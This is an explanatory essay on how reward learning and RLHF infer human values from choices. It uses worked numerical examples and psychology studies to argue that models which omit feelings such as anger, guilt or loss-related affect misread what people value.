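# Inferring human values from choices when the assumed utility omits affect

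## How a system infers what people value from what they choose

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do or say they prefer. A program takes in a record of human behaviour, such as the routes drivers chose or the chatbot answers raters liked better, and produces a function that gives each outcome a number. The higher the number, the more the people in the record seem to want that outcome. Economists have fitted functions of this kind to choices since the 1970s. AI developers adopted the idea because nobody knows how to write down some goals by hand, and it is easier to learn them by watching people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example, borrowed from earlier work, of scrambling an egg.

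Any method that infers values from choices needs an assumption about how wanting something leads to choosing it. The usual assumption is that people choose what is best by a consistent standard of their own, but occasionally make random mistakes. This leaves out affect, meaning feelings and the bodily states that go with them, such as anger, dread, craving or a bad mood.

A man selling a bicycle turns down a buyer who insults him and then offers £50 more than anyone else has. Perhaps avoiding business with people who abuse him is worth more than £50 to him. Or perhaps he wanted the extra £50 but was too angry to take it, and will regret his refusal by evening. A program that haggles on his behalf should turn such buyers away if the first explanation is right, but accept their offers if the second is.

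Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, give a starker example. Someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values depends on the mental process that led to it. An algorithm that uses a ready-made classifier to identify actions takes its answer from the classifier. It cannot learn a better one because its data never include the mental steps between reward and action.

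### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

A reward function, r(s, a), gives a person's payoff for taking action *a* in situation *s*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the bicycle seller, the situation is a rude buyer with £50 extra, the actions are to accept or refuse, and the policy is how often he would do each. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward a person pursues from the actions they take. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

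The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences in Google Maps that they believe is the method's largest published application. The model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat and Rust construct one trivially by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This "reward" fits any behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the true one and can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. The true reward is not identifiable from the behaviour, meaning that even unlimited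 data of that kind would not determine it uniquely. So a good fit to past choices is weak evidence that a learner has found what people value, and much depends on the assumptions used to narrow down the possible reward functions.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

If a learner took all behaviour to be optimal, one careless choice could rule out the correct reward. Two papers of the following decade therefore brought in probabilities: Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and Ziebart and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), who had noisy and imperfect driving data to deal with. Both lead to some version of the Boltzmann choice rule:

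$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here *u(a)* is the utility of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options. In a chain of decisions, *u(a)* includes the value of whatever the option leads to later. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in utility. The person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if that product is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2.

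β has no meaning apart from the unit of utility, a point that *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit. Count the seller's money in pence and β must shrink a hundredfold to describe the same man.

The exponential form of the Boltzmann rule can be derived by assuming that each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the Boltzmann rule follows exactly. Economists and computer scientists interpret the shock differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models it stands for something the chooser knows and the observer does not, so the choice is still optimal. Bayesian IRL treats it as an error of optimisation.

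The standard economic model of choice includes random shocks, which it assumes average zero in every situation and are drawn independently each time. Anger can resemble such a shock, but a man's anger at people who insult him does not average zero over the occasions when people insult him.

### What makes the assumed utility normative

Decision theorists call an account of choice normative when it describes how a consistent person would choose, even if real people choose differently. Such a person ranks the options by their outcomes, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and chooses the highest-ranked option. The Boltzmann rule adds noise to this ideal to describe actual people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that modellers usually include random noise in the mechanism of choice because people have cognitive limits.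 Every departure from the ideal then counts as an error with no meaning of its own.

The Boltzmann rule is an odd model of human limits, because someone who followed it exactly would have to estimate the value of every action without error, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, and then choose partly at random. Rawat and Rust concede that humans, who now routinely lose to chess programs, cannot be perfect optimisers, and that few researchers have worked out how to infer the rewards of people who are not.

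The rule combines the reward, which is what the person is after, with the planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and moods. On the dignity reading, the bicycle seller's reward includes self-respect and his planner is ordinary. On the anger reading, his reward is only money, but insults distort his planner. A learner that fixes the planner in advance as "Boltzmann, β = 1" has to explain his behaviour entirely by the reward. If a person's actual planner works differently, the learner's model is misspecified.

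### The update from choices to values

Ramachandran and Amir's method begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any data come in. Each observed choice then multiplies that probability by the chance of the choice under that reward:

$$P(r \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \;\propto\; P(r)\times P(a_1 \mid r)\times \dots \times P(a_n \mid r)$$

Suppose £50 is one unit of utility, β = 1, and the program compares two candidate rewards. Under the money reward, accepting the rude buyer's offer is worth one unit more than refusing it. Under the dignity reward, refusing also brings two units of self-respect, so even after the lost £50 it is worth one unit more than accepting. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives a refusal a probability of 0.27 under the money reward and 0.73 under the dignity reward.

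Most people like £50, so let the prior be 0.8 for money and 0.2 for dignity. After one refusal the dignity reward has a probability of

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.73}{0.2\times 0.73+0.8\times 0.27}\approx 0.40$$

A second refusal raises the program's estimate to about 0.65, a third to 0.83, and a fifth to 0.97. How fast it rises depends on β. At β = 3, which assumes the man makes far fewer mistakes, a single refusal raises it to 0.83. A learner that overestimates how reliably people choose will infer too much from each choice.

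Neither candidate is "he wants the money and was angry". The calculation cannot favour a possibility that nobody put in.

### The same rule for judgements

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback mostly work from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single score, learns to predict the marks. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

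$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β set to 1. Fixing β doesn't restrict the reward model, which can rescale its scores to compensate. The bicycle seller chose something for himself, but the left side of this formula describes a rater's judgement of a piece of text, which is treated as a choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises this approach, treating demonstrations, comparisons and even a person's shove against a robot arm as choices that the person makes, often implicitly, in light of a reward.

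Training then amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The program adjusts the scores until the predicted probability that raters prefer one answer to another roughly matches how often they did in the data. Adding a constant to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero and, according to the book, a raw score should not be read as an absolute utility. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this training objective the default for reward models trained on pairwise preferences.

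Practitioners know that the Bradley–Terry formula is an idealisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that one number captures everything that makes an answer better and that it doesn't matter who does the rating, and adds that real data often violate them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives direct evidence of failure in a related use, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank chatbots by users' votes. The formula implies that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The paper finds that one score per model gets the odds wrong between near-copies, such as two versions from one laboratory. It suggests that reward models may have the same fault, but only as a hypothesis.

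### Three ways for a feeling to get in

A shopper who receives too much change returns it because she knows that keeping it would make her feel guilty all afternoon. Her guilt is anticipated affect, a feeling she expects an outcome to cause and takes into account when choosing. The guilt is as much a part of the outcome as the money, so her choice may be quite consistent. A system that infers her values from this choice will get them wrong only if its description of the outcomes includes the money but omits the guilt. Adding the guilt to the description corrects the error, but someone has to know to include it.

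Anger and craving can work differently, by changing how much each consideration counts at the moment of choice. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built artificial agents on this plan. Each agent has several goals, namely energy, safety and achievement, and a controller that can act on any mixture of them. A separate network reads the current state and sets the mixture, so that the score of an action is

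$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where *Q<sub>i</sub>* is how well the action serves goal *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>(s)* is the weight of that goal in the present state. The agents learned to switch priorities as their circumstances changed, and in a survival task they did better than agents with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues contrast this design with models that simply add emotion to the reward as one more term. They disclaim any complete model of human emotion, and agents in a simulated grid are no evidence about how anger works in people. Still, the formula makes plain what a learner would face. If the seller gives money a weight of 0.8 when calm and 0.3 when angry, a learner that fits one fixed weight will land somewhere between, on a figure that describes him in neither state and that shifts with how often the record happened to catch him angry.

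Errors can also arise when a rater records her judgement. Suppose she has just quarrelled with her landlord and marks down a curt but correct answer. Her mood is incidental affect, a feeling present at the moment of choice that the options did not cause. She has no stake in the answer, and on another day she would rate it well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out more generally that preference labels are less authoritative than answers in a mathematics dataset, because they are judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity. In this case, the rater's mood distorts the evidence by making her recorded rating differ from what she would otherwise think of the text.

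An insult can affect a seller's response to an offer in several ways. He may refuse because he expects to feel ashamed for a week if he takes the money, or because rage makes £50 seem small. If the sales site later asks him to rate the offer out of five, he may give it one star for reasons that have little to do with the price.

### Why more data does not wash it out

Random error is harmless in the long run because it has no direction. Suppose the seller cares only about the money, stays calm, and receives 100 rude offers. Under the rule above, he will mistakenly refuse about 27 of them. The 73 acceptances outweigh the 27 refusals and multiply the odds in favour of the money reward by e<sup>46</sup>, or about 10<sup>20</sup>. A program that began unsure would become almost certain, correctly, that he cares only about the money.

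Now suppose he cares about the money just as much, but each insult makes him angry enough to add two units to his inclination to refuse. He refuses about 73 offers and accepts 27. The odds shift by the same enormous factor towards the dignity reward. Another thousand offers would further increase the odds the program assigns to the wrong reward, because anger has changed his long-run refusal rate and a larger sample only measures that rate more precisely.

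Feelings distort the inferred ranking of the answers only when they go along with particular options. A mood that is equally likely to push a rater towards either answer, and with equal strength, makes her choices look less consistent. This lowers the best-fitting β but doesn't change the ranking.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation in which the false certainty builds up day by day. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Writing it lowers her utility by one unit, and the program must infer how much she values having it done. A consistent chooser would write it on the first day or never. Alice procrastinates because she is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to effort required today. After she has waited six days, a program that models her as a consistent chooser plus noise infers with near-certainty that she does not care about the paper. When she writes it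 on the last possible day, the estimate returns roughly to where it started, because under that model the most likely explanation for the whole sequence is that Alice behaves very erratically. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never arrived at the false certainty because the programmers had included her actual weakness among the possibilities.

Measuring how accurately a system predicts behaviour does little to reveal errors in the values it infers. Suppose someone does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A program that models them as loving dull work will still predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

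In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that a constant β assumes uniform random noise, whereas real raters have systematic biases. They use a language model to estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a bias, and lower β for the suspect ones. But a lower β only moves the predicted choice towards an even split, so it can discount the seller's refusals without turning them into evidence that he wanted the £50. The method also needs a judge that can already recognise the bias, and Horter and colleagues gave theirs 20 annotated examples of each kind to improve its estimates.

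Watching the seller with polite buyers doesn't help either, because he accepts their extra £50 under both readings. It would be more informative if he rang the rude buyer an hour later and took the offer. Even then, someone would have to decide that this later choice reflects his values better than his earlier refusal did. That decision is a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value and what counts as error, and there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot supply it.

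## Choosing between options that pay the same: feelings as a missing term

Asking people how they feel while they are choosing can provide evidence that their choices alone can't. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 713 people, reported in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*. Standard models of learning from reward predict people's choices from the money each option has paid them before. In all three experiments, people also went by how each option had made them feel, over and above the money, including in one experiment where every option paid the same on average.

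### A history of money and a history of feeling

The participants played a "two-armed bandit", a game named after the slot machine. On each turn they saw two abstract images, picked one, and won or lost money as a result. They had to learn by trial and error which images paid well.

In study 1, 101 undergraduates played for amounts between a $5 loss and a $5 win, and after each choice they saw what the other image would have paid. On two-thirds of the turns, they rated the valence of their feelings (how pleasant or unpleasant they were). In study 2, 191 adults recruited online chose between images that won or lost $2, with chances that drifted during the game. They reported how the chosen image or its result had made them feel, rather than how they felt in general.

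The model of choice keeps two running averages for each image. The reward history, *Q*, follows the money:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here *r* is what the image has just paid, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. If α is 0.5, an image that starts at zero and pays $2 twice in a row moves to $1 and then to $1.50. The feeling history, *A*, works in the same way, with the pleasantness of the result, *v*, in place of the payment:

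$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \alpha\,(v - A)$$

The two histories then jointly determine the choice between images 1 and 2:

$$\log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \beta_Q\,(Q_1 - Q_2) + \beta_A\,(A_1 - A_2) + \text{habit}$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing image 1, which is 0 if the person is equally likely to choose either image and positive if they are more likely to choose image 1. The habit term allows for people's tendency to repeat their choices. Without the habit and feeling terms, the equation is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with the reward history as the utility.

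An option's history of rewards can differ from its history of feelings because the same payment doesn't always feel the same. Parr and colleagues give the example of an investor who earns a modest return on one share during a boom and an equal return on another during a slump. The two shares have equal reward histories, but the investor feels worse about the first because everything else was doing better. In the ratings, they found that three things separately influenced how a result felt: the amount itself, how it compared with what the person expected, and how it compared with what the other choice would have brought. They fitted a formula for *v* to the ratings and used its estimates to build up *A*.

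| Study | People analysed | Weight of reward history, β<sub>Q</sub> | Weight of feeling history, β<sub>A</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.35) |
| 2 | 120 | 1.59 (1.36 to 1.86) | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) |
| 3 | 323 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.64) |

The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals. If the model is right, the true weight has a 95 per cent probability of lying within them. The numbers of people are lower than the numbers recruited because Parr and colleagues dropped participants who failed attention checks, skipped too many ratings or kept pressing the same side. In studies 1 and 2 they put both histories on a common scale, so each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. In study 1, if two options are otherwise evenly matched, a reward history better by that amount raises the probability of choosing an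 option from 50 to 67 per cent, while an equally large advantage in feeling history raises it to 55 per cent.

Studies 1 and 2 are inconclusive for two reasons. First, the experimenters built in differences in pay between the images, while differences in feeling arose only as a by-product, which favoured money in the comparison. Second, and more seriously, the formula for *v* computes feelings largely from payments. If people learn about money in some way that the formula for *Q* doesn't quite capture, *A* could reflect what *Q* misses and be mistaken for an effect of feeling.

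### Same pay, different feelings

Study 3, with 421 undergraduates, was designed to address both problems. At the start of every turn, a box at the top of the screen showed a win or a loss of $2. The participant then chose an image as before. Half the time the computer applied the image's result, and half the time it applied the amount in the box regardless of the choice. Each image was equally likely to win 5 cents, lose 5 cents or pay nothing. The participants didn't know this and were told to work out which shapes were better.

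Someone who gets 5 cents has missed out on $2 if the box shows a $2 win, and has avoided losing $2 if it shows a $2 loss. The higher the amount in the box, the worse people felt about the result of their image. This effect (−0.14 in standardised units) was weaker than that of the result itself (0.47), but it gave Parr and colleagues the source of feeling they needed, one that had no bearing on what an image paid.

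The amount that happened to be in the box when an image paid out influenced participants' choices, which it would not do for someone who learned only from money. Parr and colleagues replaced the feeling history in their model with a running average of the box amounts that had accompanied each image's results. This average had a weight of −0.13 (−0.16 to −0.09), so people tended to avoid images whose results had come when the box showed a win.

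Parr and colleagues also looked at what was left of each rating after subtracting the formula's prediction. This remainder is partly careless clicking and partly real feeling that the formula missed, and it was almost uncorrelated with the payment. In later choices, participants preferred images that had felt better than predicted, with a weight of 0.11 (0.08 to 0.15). If people learned from money alone, the remainder should not have predicted these choices. This is a good answer to the worry that *A* merely reflects the payment.

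In a last test, Parr and colleagues simulated 250 sets of choices from the full model and another 250 from the same model with the weight on feelings set to zero. The full model reproduced the real participants' behaviour almost exactly. The simulated players without feelings ignored the box, as expected. They were also much less likely than real people to repeat a choice that had just paid well, so part of what looks like a response to money is a response to the pleasure of getting it.

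In study 3 feelings outweighed money, the reverse of studies 1 and 2. The difference between the two weights was 0.22, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.45, which barely excludes zero. Parr and colleagues say that their studies don't establish the relative importance of feelings and money, because the weights changed so much with the design of the task. The safer conclusion is that the weight on feelings is above zero. They registered that prediction before collecting the data for study 3, but not for the earlier two.

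Others had already found that ratings of feelings predict choices. In *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task*, Jäger, Boltzmann and colleagues (2020) asked 25 students how they would feel if they gambled on a symbol and how they would feel if they passed. The difference between the two ratings best predicted what they did. But a student who has nearly decided to gamble may rate gambling as pleasant because of that. In study 3, by contrast, the participants had no influence over the box.

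A sceptic could argue that people simply judge a payment against a reference point, such as the amount in the box, and that this judgement, rather than a feeling, produces both the rating and the later choice. Parr and colleagues reply that a judgement which alters how pleasant an experience is counts as a component of affect, which settles the question partly by definition. The distinction matters less for inferring values, because a utility that depends only on the money received omits the effect under either description.

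The participants' motive is harder to determine. They may have avoided the image because they expected it to disappoint them again (anticipated affect), or merely because it had acquired a bad association. Either way, avoiding it gained them nothing, because the box amounts were unrelated to the images. Choosing it again would pay no less and, as far as the box was concerned, feel no worse. A program given only the choices would infer that people preferred some images to others, and might wrongly treat that preference as worth satisfying.

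### What a learner without the feeling term infers

The following example uses invented numbers. It takes from Parr and colleagues' model the idea that money and feeling both affect a choice, but they didn't study programs that infer values.

A courier picks delivery jobs from an app. When she compares two jobs, let Δ*R* be the difference in pay in pounds and Δ*F* the difference in how pleasant the jobs are. Her choices follow

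$$\log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = b\,\Delta R + c\,\Delta F$$

where *b* is the weight she gives to money and *c* the weight she gives to feeling. The app records the pay and her choices but nothing about how she feels, so it fits a rule with a single weight, *w*:

$$\log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = w\,\Delta R$$

Suppose that in her town the customers who pay well are also friendly, and each extra pound comes with *k* extra units of pleasantness. Then Δ*F* = *k*Δ*R*, and substituting this into the first formula gives

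$$\log\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = b\,\Delta R + ck\,\Delta R = (b + ck)\,\Delta R$$

The app will therefore settle on *w* = *b* + *ck*. With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the fitted weight is 1.5, which is 50 per cent more than the weight she gives to money itself. The app predicts that she will take the better-paid of two jobs that differ by a pound 82 per cent of the time, which is how often she takes it. Her choices will keep matching the app's predictions however many deliveries she makes, so there will be no misfit to notice.

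Then she moves to night shifts. The best-paid jobs now go to bars full of drunk people who shout at her, and each extra pound comes with three units of unpleasantness, so *k* = −3. Her choices now follow a weight of 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, but the app still uses 1.5. It predicts that she will take the better-paid job 82 per cent of the time, but she takes it only 38 per cent of the time. She hasn't changed, as *b* and *c* are the same, but the app now has the sign of the weight wrong, so it gives the highest probability to the jobs she is least likely to take.

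The app's error in predicting the log-odds for a difference of one pound is *c* times the change in *k*, here 0.5 × 4 = 2. The app predicts the wrong sign once *k* falls below −*b*/*c*, which is −2 for this courier. A smaller change in circumstances is enough to cause this for a person who gives more weight to feelings or less to money.

Advice can be right even when the prediction behind it is wrong. Sending the courier to the bars is a mistake if her dislike of being shouted at is part of what she values, but not if she would rather have had the money, as the bicycle seller would under the anger interpretation. The daytime figure of 1.5 is ambiguous in the same way. It is a fair estimate of how much she wants a pound that comes with a friendly customer, but it overstates how much she wants the pound alone.

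*k* can be negative even if nobody is rude, as long as extra money tends to come with something unpleasant, such as guilt or boredom. It might also drift while the jobs stay the same, because people judge results partly by what they expected. In the studies by Parr and colleagues, larger payments from the images always felt better, so nothing there corresponds to −3. The closest parallel is the amount in the box, because a higher amount made the results of the images feel worse.

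### When the feeling has nothing to do with the reward

Omitting a feeling does less harm if the feeling is unrelated to pay. Suppose the courier is frightened of a dog that is equally likely to be on the route of the better-paid or the worse-paid job, and that it shifts her log-odds by 2 against the job that would take her past it. When two jobs differ by a pound, she takes the better-paid one 95 per cent of the time if the dog is on the other route (log-odds of 3) and 27 per cent of the time if the dog is on the better-paid route (log-odds of −1). The average is 61 per cent, so an app that leaves out the dog will fit a weight of 0.45 on pay when the true weight is 1.

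The weight has shrunk but kept its sign. In ordinary linear regression it wouldn't have shrunk, because omitting a cause unrelated to the one being studied leaves the estimate right on average. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) shows that random assignment does not protect a logistic analysis from this problem as it does a linear one. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) explains that a logistic model fixes the size of the random part of the choice in advance. When a predictor is missing, unexplained variation grows, but the model can't enlarge the random part to account for it, so the other weights shrink.

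As with the rater's passing moods, the courier looks less consistent than she is, but the app still ranks the jobs by pay.

Most feelings will be partly related to the reward and partly not, so the two distortions will mix. In study 3, for example, payments and the feelings they caused had a correlation of 0.61. With both the dog and the friendly customers present, and *k* back at 1, the customers raise the app's estimate from 1 to 1.5, but the dog lowers it to 0.73. The app now underestimates how much she cares about money, even though pleasant feelings go with higher pay. Knowing the direction of the link between feelings and pay is therefore not enough to tell the direction of the error. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a taste for risk that leads people both to drink and to smoke.

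Reducing every inferred weight by a standard percentage can't correct for omitted feelings, because the omission may make a weight too high, make it too low or reverse its sign.

### What it takes to put the term back

If somebody had recorded how the courier felt, the two settings together would determine *b* and *c*. By day *b* + *c* = 1.5, and at night *b* − 3*c* = −0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *c* = 0.5, so *b* = 1. Without the feelings, the app can still detect a problem, because the fitted weight drops from 1.5 to −0.5 when she changes shifts, but it can't distinguish between the jobs becoming nastier and her no longer needing the money.

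Parr and colleagues had much better data than such an app. Each participant in study 3 made 144 choices and rated their feelings after every one. The experimenters knew every amount that might have influenced those ratings because they had set them all. They still needed a fitted model of valence before they could estimate how much feelings affected choice. The trip records behind the Google Maps model of route preferences don't show how the drivers felt.

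Even ratings can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In study 1, which asked people how they felt at that moment, the comparison between results and expectations accounted for about half of the pattern in the ratings. In study 2, which asked how a particular image or result had made them feel, that comparison accounted for only 4 per cent, and the amount of money accounted for 71 per cent. Parr and colleagues suspect that the second wording drew people's attention to the payment. The games also differed in other ways, but if Parr and colleagues are right, a program would infer a different feeling term for the same person depending on the wording of the question.

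Asking people about their feelings may also change how they use them. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Emotion*, reports that people get better at predicting their own feelings over the course of a task. The improvement depended on having to report those feelings, and people who had already done the task without giving ratings did not show the same gain. So the weight of 0.51 in study 3 describes people who had to consider their feelings 144 times, and it may be lower in people who aren't asked.

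It is also unclear what a rating of pleasantness measures. *Emotion and prediction errors*, a commentary on related experiments by Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, points out that a rating may reflect a bodily state, an urge to act or a judgement that something matters, and that any of these could be what influences the choice. Parr and colleagues measured only valence, in a game for small sums that probably didn't provoke strong feelings, so their weights can't be used to predict how rage or craving would affect choices.

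The weight on feelings, *c*, may depend on the situation, although the courier example kept it fixed. In *Time matters*, Jäger and Rüsseler (2025) had students gamble for points. Before each choice, the students rated how they felt, how they expected to feel right after the result, and how they expected to feel about their final score. Their choices depended more on the feelings they expected right after the result when doing well meant accepting losses along the way, and more on the feelings they expected about their final score when it meant passing up small gains. A program that had learned the right *c* in one of these games could still make errors in the other.

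The box in study 3 worked because the experimenters knew that it changed feelings without changing what the images paid. Someone with only a record of choices might find a natural equivalent, such as weather that worsens a courier's mood without changing what the jobs pay. But weather can also make the roads slower or more dangerous, so using it this way requires already knowing that it affects her choices only through her mood.

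## Turning down a favourable gamble: does the feeling belong to the value?

A researcher offers a student a coin toss. She wins £10 on heads and loses £6 on tails. She would gain £2 on average, but she turns the bet down. Many people would do the same. According to *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, a 2017 paper, people typically avoid a 50-50 bet unless they stand to win about twice as much as they could lose.

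A program that counts every pound equally can treat one refusal as a slip. If she keeps refusing, it has to change her utility function, and the simplest change is to multiply losses by a factor λ. The bet is then worth

$$0.5\times 10 - 0.5\times 6\lambda = 5 - 3\lambda$$

which is negative if λ is above 1.67. Suppose β is 1 per pound and she accepts such bets 27 per cent of the time. Her log-odds of accepting are −1, so λ must be 2. The program concludes that she dislikes losing a pound twice as much as she likes winning one.

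Suppose the program decides on 100 such bets for her, one at a time. With λ at 2 it rejects them all, which costs her £200 on average. Accepting them all would have given her a 0.6 per cent chance of losing money overall. Rejecting them serves her well if λ reflects something she cares about, but not if it reflects a momentary fear of tails.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar confusion in robots that move among people. The paper argues that if a learner assumes people simply average over the possible outcomes, it may mistake their sensitivity to risk for a difference in how good the outcomes are. The paper tries a learner based on cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight rare events and losses. This learner recovered rewards with lower regret, meaning that acting on them came closer to the best possible behaviour. The paper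 leaves tests with human subjects to future work.

Even if a learner estimates λ correctly, the estimate doesn't show what λ stands for. The student may feel a £6 loss more strongly than a £6 win, she may wrongly expect to, or she may feel both equally strongly but give the bad feeling more weight when she decides.

### Measuring feelings separately from bets

In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) measured people's feelings about money in one task and used those feelings to predict choices in another. They recruited 59 people and analysed 56. Everyone started with £12 and won or lost real money on two trials picked at random.

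In each trial of the feelings task, participants were told of either a possible win or a possible loss of between 20p and £12. They then picked one of two shapes, one of which led to that win or loss and the other to nothing. No shape appeared twice, so participants could not learn which to pick. In half the blocks they rated in advance how happy or unhappy a result would make them, and in the other half they rated how they felt after it.

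Charpentier and colleagues fitted ten formulas to the ratings. The best overall was

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} s\,x^{\rho} & \text{for a win of } x\\ -s\,x^{\rho} & \text{for a loss of } x\end{cases}$$

where *s* sets how strong the feelings are and ρ sets how fast they level off as the amount grows. The average ρ was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones. Doubling an amount therefore made the expected feeling only about 43 per cent stronger, and the experienced feeling about 34 per cent stronger.

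In the gambling task, the same people made about 300 choices between a sure amount and an even gamble. Some gambles were mixed, with a possible win and a possible loss, like the student's. Others offered only wins or only losses. Charpentier and colleagues used each person's own *F* to calculate a feeling for every amount, and then fitted

$$\log\frac{P(\text{gamble})}{P(\text{sure})} = \omega_G\,\frac{F(G)}{2} + \omega_L\,\frac{F(L)}{2} - \omega_S\,F(S)$$

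Here *G* is the better result of the gamble, *L* is the worse one, and *S* is the sure amount. Each ω is the weight the person gives to the corresponding feeling, and the halves are the probabilities.

They compared this model with five that used money in place of feelings. One used plain pounds, one used the logarithm of pounds, and three used versions of prospect theory with each person's own aversion to losses, to risk or to both. They estimated those aversions from half of the choices and compared all the models on the other half. They did this 100 times, splitting the choices differently each time, and the feelings models outperformed all five others in 99. Every split used the same 56 people, so this shows that the result didn't depend on a particular split of the choices. Charpentier and colleagues also replicated their findings in two further studies, which provide the evidence that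 the result holds for other people.

This is a weaker challenge to money-only utility than it may seem, because *F* depends only on the amount of money. A learner with no information about feelings could use the same curve as its utility of money and make identical predictions. In Parr and colleagues' third study, by contrast, the amount in the box changed people's feelings while the pay stayed the same. Charpentier and colleagues add a measurement of feelings that doesn't come from the choices, which makes it possible to see what λ consists of.

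### Losses that feel no worse but count for more

Losing an amount changed people's ratings as much as winning it did. Based on the average figures for expected feelings, the student would rate winning £10 at +2.79 and losing £6 at −2.14. If she gave both feelings equal weight, she would take the bet.

In the gambling task, people gave feelings about losses more weight than feelings about wins. The student will refuse the gamble if she weights the loss more than 1.30 times as heavily as the win. This threshold was 1.67 when utility rose in a straight line with money. It is lower here because feelings level off as the amounts grow, so £10 counts for less relative to £6.

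The extra weight appeared only in mixed gambles, so a learner that gives each person a single λ will get some of their choices wrong. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that a win and a loss compete for attention when they appear together, and the loss gets more of it. They acknowledge that people may instead feel losses more strongly in some way their ratings don't reveal.

When one model included both the raw ratings and the amounts in pounds, losses carried extra weight through the ratings but not through the pounds. The more extra weight people gave to feelings about losses, the more loss averse they were (a correlation of 0.56 for expected feelings). This is weak support, since both measures come from the same gambling task.

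When the stakes are larger, losses may well feel worse than equal wins. Charpentier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this with imaginary stakes of $200. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, found a similar asymmetry in British household surveys covering 13,969 people over 17 years. People's scores on a 36-point scale of well-being were 1.06 points lower when they were worse off than the year before, and 0.52 points higher when they were better off. The ratio is 2.05, close to the classic estimate of λ. But the surveys didn't record how much better or worse off people were, so the typical loss may have been larger than the typical gain.

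Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report in their review that how happy people are after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse they are when choosing. This is evidence against the idea that λ comes from how losses feel, because if it did, the people who suffer most from losing should be the most reluctant to risk it.

### Expecting to feel more than one does

The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. For example, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that students overestimated how happy or unhappy their dormitory would make them, and that college professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (2021) describes the bias as robust but adds that recent work has found methodological problems in some of the studies behind it.

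In Charpentier and colleagues' experiment, the bias grew with the stakes. By their average figures, people overestimated the feeling from winning or losing £1 by about 5 per cent and from £12 by about 30 per cent.

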